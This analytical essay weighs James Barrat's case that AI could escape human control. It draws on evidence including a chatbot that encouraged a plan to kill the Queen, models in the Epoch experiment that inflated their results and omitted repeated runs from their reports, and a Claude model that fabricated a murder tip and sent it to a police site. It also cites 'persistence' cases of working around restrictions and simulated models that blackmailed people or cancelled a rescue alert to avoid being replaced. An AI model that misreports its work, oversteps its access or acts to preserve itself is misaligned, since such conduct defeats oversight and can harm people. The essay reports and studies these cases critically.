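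Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by December, but that the idea of killing the Queen came before his illness. The chatbot had produced messages supporting the killing, but the judge also accepted that Chail gave up the attempt because he remembered its message that his purpose was to live.

Chail received nine years in prison and a further five on licence, Lee (2023) reports in *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years*. The court record shows that a chatbot encouraged a man who already had a plan, but not that it drew him into the plan. Nobody died, so the case is not an example of homicide.

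The record also shows how hard it can be to stop seeing a mind in a chatbot, a tendency the prosecution's psychiatrist described as common among users. On 18 December, Chail asked whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and the app answered that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real. The psychiatrist believed that Chail always knew he was talking to software, but Hilliard concluded that Chail tested the idea at times without accepting the results, and that he believed he was communicating with an angel through the app.

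Barrat's claim about suicide has less support. He had made a similar claim about one death in his 2023 preface. The Blinkist summary of his book describes a Belgian man who ended his life after weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. Such conversations may not cause the deaths that follow them, because people already in despair may be the ones who turn to a chatbot. To establish the cause, an investigator would need the messages and the person's earlier history, as Hilliard had in Chail's case. Without that evidence, Barrat's causal claim about suicide is unproven.

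### Different causes, different remedies

Most deepfakes are made deliberately by users, so the law can punish the people who make or sell them. Labels are a weaker remedy because a forger has an incentive to leave them off. EU rules have required labels on deepfakes since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU also requires generators to put machine-readable marks in their output, which doesn't depend on the user's honesty.

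In political persuasion, a chatbot's design matters as well as the intent behind it. The instructions and training that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, so a developer who measures only persuasion will miss the loss of accuracy. But safeguards at the large companies would not be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-source model and added a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

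Bias comes largely from the data, and developers have to measure it before they can correct it. The law that banned nudification apps also added a provision on bias detection to the AI Act, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

Emotional influence depends on the user as well as the chatbot's design. The EU's August rules require chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, which may help people who are unsure. But a week before his arrest, Chail had read that he was dealing with AI. For someone in his state, a safer chatbot would have to refuse to encourage talk of killing and dying, and direct him to human help.

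## Barrat's argument from today's failures to uncontrollable superintelligence

Barrat ends the summary of his 2025 book by calling today's "unpredictable, sometimes baffling AI" just a preview of what AGI and superintelligence could bring. If he is right, an invented academic study and a machine that escapes human control have a common cause, and the small failure is early evidence of the large one. He doesn't lay out his reasoning step by step. The numbering below is not his, but his summary, the published excerpt and the WXXI interview together amount to this argument:

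1. The makers of AI models cannot explain how the models work.
2. As models grow, they gain abilities that nobody planned.
3. Competition drives companies to release them anyway.
4. More capable systems will have the same flaws and more power to do harm.
5. People will therefore fail to control them.

The claims about explanation, unplanned abilities and competition concern AI that already exists, so researchers can test them now. The claim about more capable systems is a forecast. The conclusion also needs an unlisted assumption about what such systems would try to do.

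### Models that nobody can fully explain

Barrat quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, as saying of generative AI that "we have absolutely no idea how it works". Barrat was more careful when he spoke to WXXI, saying that researchers understand how a model turns words into numbers and looks for the next word, but have only a low-resolution view of what happens in between.

The careful version is closer to the truth. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the calculations inside one of the company's Claude models. They found that certain internal signals led the model, by default, to decline questions about a person. Other signals, which became active for familiar names, switched the refusal off. This could happen even when the model had learned little about the person beyond the name,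 and it then hallucinated an answer. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it is far from being able to check a whole model.

People can control some things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, because they knew from experience what it does. Developers similarly learn what a model does by testing it. But they can test only the situations they think of, and Barrat is worried about a machine more inventive than its testers. Understanding how such a machine works would matter much more than it did for aspirin.

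### Unplanned abilities

Barrat's examples of emergent properties are translating languages and writing code, which models learned although nobody programmed them to. This is true but not very surprising, because nobody programs any of a language model's abilities by hand, and the training text contains many translations and computer programs. The claim becomes worrying if nobody could have predicted the abilities, because developers can't prepare for a dangerous skill that appears without warning.

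Early evidence seemed to show exactly that. On some tests, small models scored close to zero and models above a certain size suddenly did well. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University proposed a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many of the tests gave no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that a model must get all of them right, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing the task is then the chance of completing one step, multiplied by itself ten times:

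| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 60 per cent |

Someone who counted only completed tasks would see almost no progress and then a leap, although the model had been improving steadily at each step. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models to give nearly correct answers some credit, the sudden jumps became smooth improvement.

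Scoring methods don't explain every sudden jump in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their ability to predict text passed a certain threshold. This was true even with a measure that gave partial credit.

Even if AI skills improve smoothly and their sudden emergence is a "mirage", the danger can still rise suddenly. A criminal who needs ten steps to break into a bank's computers gains little from an AI that can manage only nine. Developers who measure each step separately might see the danger coming, a possibility that Barrat's summary doesn't mention. He also suggests that complex AI might develop "strange new motivations". That would need separate evidence, because a model can acquire an unplanned skill, such as translation, without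 acquiring an unplanned aim.

### Competition and the slow route

In the book excerpt, Barrat writes that the big technology companies "advance AI as fast as they can without safeguards". He reports that Google and Microsoft cut trust and safety staff as late as March 2024, and that Microsoft had already dismissed its whole team for ethical AI innovation. Industry analysts said money was moving from safety to products, though the companies gave no explanation.

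More recent evidence supports Barrat on speed. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Two months later an outside group estimated that Anthropic was improving its own models about twice as fast as a year before, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A company can believe that everyone should slow down and still not want to do so alone. Barrat's phrase "without safeguards" is less accurate, because Anthropic invited the group in and gave it internal data, although the company was about to sell shares to the public and had reason to look responsible.

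The excerpt describes what Barrat calls the slow route to the intelligence explosion. On this route, AI takes people's jobs, and they lose their income and with it their influence over lobbies and politicians, without any machine escaping. Barrat quotes the AI safety researcher Peter Park, who says the companies want to reduce "the economic leverage of humans to zero" and have no plan for protecting people's rights afterwards.

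Barrat's employment figures don't show that this is under way. He points to 260,000 jobs lost in the technology industry in 2023, but ChatGPT was only a month old when that year began and can hardly have replaced most of those workers. In one forecast he cites, from the Brookings Institution, AI displaces 1.3 to 2.3 million US jobs by 2030 and creates 1.4 to 2.4 million, so there could be no net loss. In another, from the McKinsey Global Institute, it displaces 400 to 800 million workers worldwide and creates only 130 to 230 million jobs. These forecasts differ too much to show that a large loss is likely, though it remains possible.

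Political influence also doesn't depend entirely on having a job. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians court their votes. But pensioners' income comes from savings and from taxes on other people's work. If AI did most of the work, they would depend on its owners or on laws that made the owners share. The slow route doesn't require superintelligence or a hostile machine, so it could be a danger even if the rest of Barrat's argument were wrong.

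### Can a system that makes things up be dangerous?

A chatbot that invents its references seems unlikely to threaten human control. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that gives this objection to Barrat's argument some support. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better training technique. It compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

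On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gains. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent once Epoch accounted for this. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reported more success than they had achieved. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described the repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its own.

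This matters for I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, because a machine designing its own successor must be able to do this kind of research without help. Unreliable reports slow the research down, since people have to check every result. They are also a problem of control, because a supervisor who trusted the write-ups would have believed that both models had succeeded. Greater ability didn't remove this flaw. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the published technique, got the best score by partly rebuilding it and presented the result without mentioning its source.

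METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, the pace of improvement doubled, and without AI's help it would have risen by only about 20 per cent. But the estimate of a doubling is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the estimate either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

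Epoch's result and METR's are compatible. Epoch tested whether AI working alone could match a human discovery it had not seen, whereas METR measured a company in which engineers use AI and can discard its mistakes. METR's finding also applies mainly to well-specified tasks, where made-up results do least harm because a program or another model can catch them when grading the answer. METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Even the newest models fall short on less well-specified work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own offices.

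So present AI is too unreliable to carry out an intelligence explosion alone, but it can still help people build better AI faster, which weakens the objection.

A system can also do harm without being especially capable if people give it enough access. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in and sent the site's tip form, according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the model had made up an eyewitness account. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it in the site's records, labelled as spam, and it had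 never reached an investigator.

In a chat window, the same invention would have been a few lines of false text, but because the model could use a live website, it became a false report about a murder. This is the best evidence for Barrat's claim that old flaws become more dangerous as AI gains power, although the power in this case was only permission to use the web. Anthropic said that most of the unintended actions it disclosed that month were cases of "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". A spam filter stopped the false tip, and nothing about the incident suggests that the model was pursuing a plan of its own.

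### From unexplained to uncontrollable

Barrat's conclusion depends on machines having aims that conflict with people's. He bases this premise on Omohundro's theory of basic drives, and he told WXXI that experiments now confirm it. In one experiment, he said, an AI arranged for its maker to be "gassed" in a place without oxygen because the man was planning to unplug it. He called such stories nightmares and said that "they are real".

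The experiment closest to this is in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), but it differs from Barrat's account in important ways. It was a simulation, and the man was a fictional company executive who planned to replace the model. In the scenario, he was already trapped, through no action by the model, in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and an automatic alert was about to call for help. The model could cancel the alert, and most of the models Anthropic tested did so at least some of the time.

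Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in simulations and found that models which normally refused harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage to pursue their goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's description, which attributes these choices to "deliberate strategic reasoning". Omohundro's theory predicts such behavior even when, as here, nobody has told the models to protect themselves. But the researchers had written the scenarios so that a harmful act was the obvious way for the model to keep its goal. The tests show that models can act like this, but not how often they would in ordinary use. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such case outside a simulation.

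People would lose control only if they also failed to solve the alignment problem in time. Barrat's evidence is that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, has worked on it for twenty years and hasn't "gotten anywhere". A small institute's lack of success is a reason for concern, but it is weak evidence that nobody will succeed. Barrat wants a research effort on the scale of Los Alamos, where scientists built the atomic bomb, and that would be pointless if the problem had no solution. Omohundro, whose theory Barrat relies on, says in an endorsement on the book's Goodreads page that he believes solutions exist.

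Barrat's argument therefore doesn't establish that failure is certain. It is stronger as a case for caution, because nobody has shown that a much more capable system would be safe. Current risk assessments are less alarming than Barrat's but not entirely reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

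### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics of AI companies think arguments like Barrat's do harm. In March 2023, the linguist Emily Bender and three of her co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models issued a statement replying to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that the letter's talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and filling the internet with synthetic text. They said it also made the technology look more powerful than it was and shifted responsibility from the builders to the machine.

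Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. But the experiments only measured what people said soon after reading headlines. Talk of extinction could still draw legislators' limited time and research funders' limited money away from other problems.

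The objection applies less well to Barrat in one respect, since his book criticizes generative AI before it turns to superintelligence. But he does not address disagreement about how the two are connected. The Publishers Weekly reviewer, who complained about the lack of alternative views, also reports that Barrat writes he doesn't "think we're going to make it". A reader can accept Barrat's warning without sharing his sense of timing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, endorsed the book on its Goodreads page, saying that AGI may be years or even decades away but that Barrat is right that "we are not prepared".

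### Inspection, a halt and a "chastening accident"

Barrat told WXXI that AI needs an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and that "we should stop everything until we've got that". He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without the agency's approval, but it is national regulators that license the plants. The IAEA's inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, they can inspect only the sites that the governments offer. An AI agency with the same powers could not forbid a company to train a model, and it would be weakest in the United States and China, which lead in AI. Barrat's idea is closer to a worldwide version of the aviation rules he mentioned in the same interview.

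Software is also harder to track than uranium. Kirkus Reviews says the book includes a comparison between releasing open-source code and publishing the plans for a nuclear bomb. If the comparison is right, inspectors would arrive too late for any model that people had already copied. They could do more about future models, because the data centres that train the largest ones are big and use a lot of electricity. METR's work at Anthropic was a small, voluntary version of such an inspection. Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish, which shows why inspectors would need legal rights.

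A listener objected that China and Russia would carry on despite the halt. Barrat replied that he hopes China also wants to survive, and that he expects fear to bring the two countries together. He wants to stop first and set up inspections afterwards, but without inspectors no government could be sure that its rivals had stopped.

Barrat has little confidence that any of this will happen in time. He borrows the term "chastening accident" from the ethicist Wendell Wallach for an accident bad enough to make people change course but mild enough for them to recover. Barrat wishes for such an accident with AI but doesn't expect one, because he thinks the problems AI causes will be "terminal".

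Smaller accidents with software have already led to new rules. Barrat's summary mentions the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading made US share prices plunge faster than people could react. The following month, regulators approved automatic pauses in trading individual shares. The EU banned nudification apps after the outcry over Grok's images of real people. In both cases people could still stop the software and had time to write a rule. Barrat doubts whether an accident frightening enough to bring about a halt would leave them that time.
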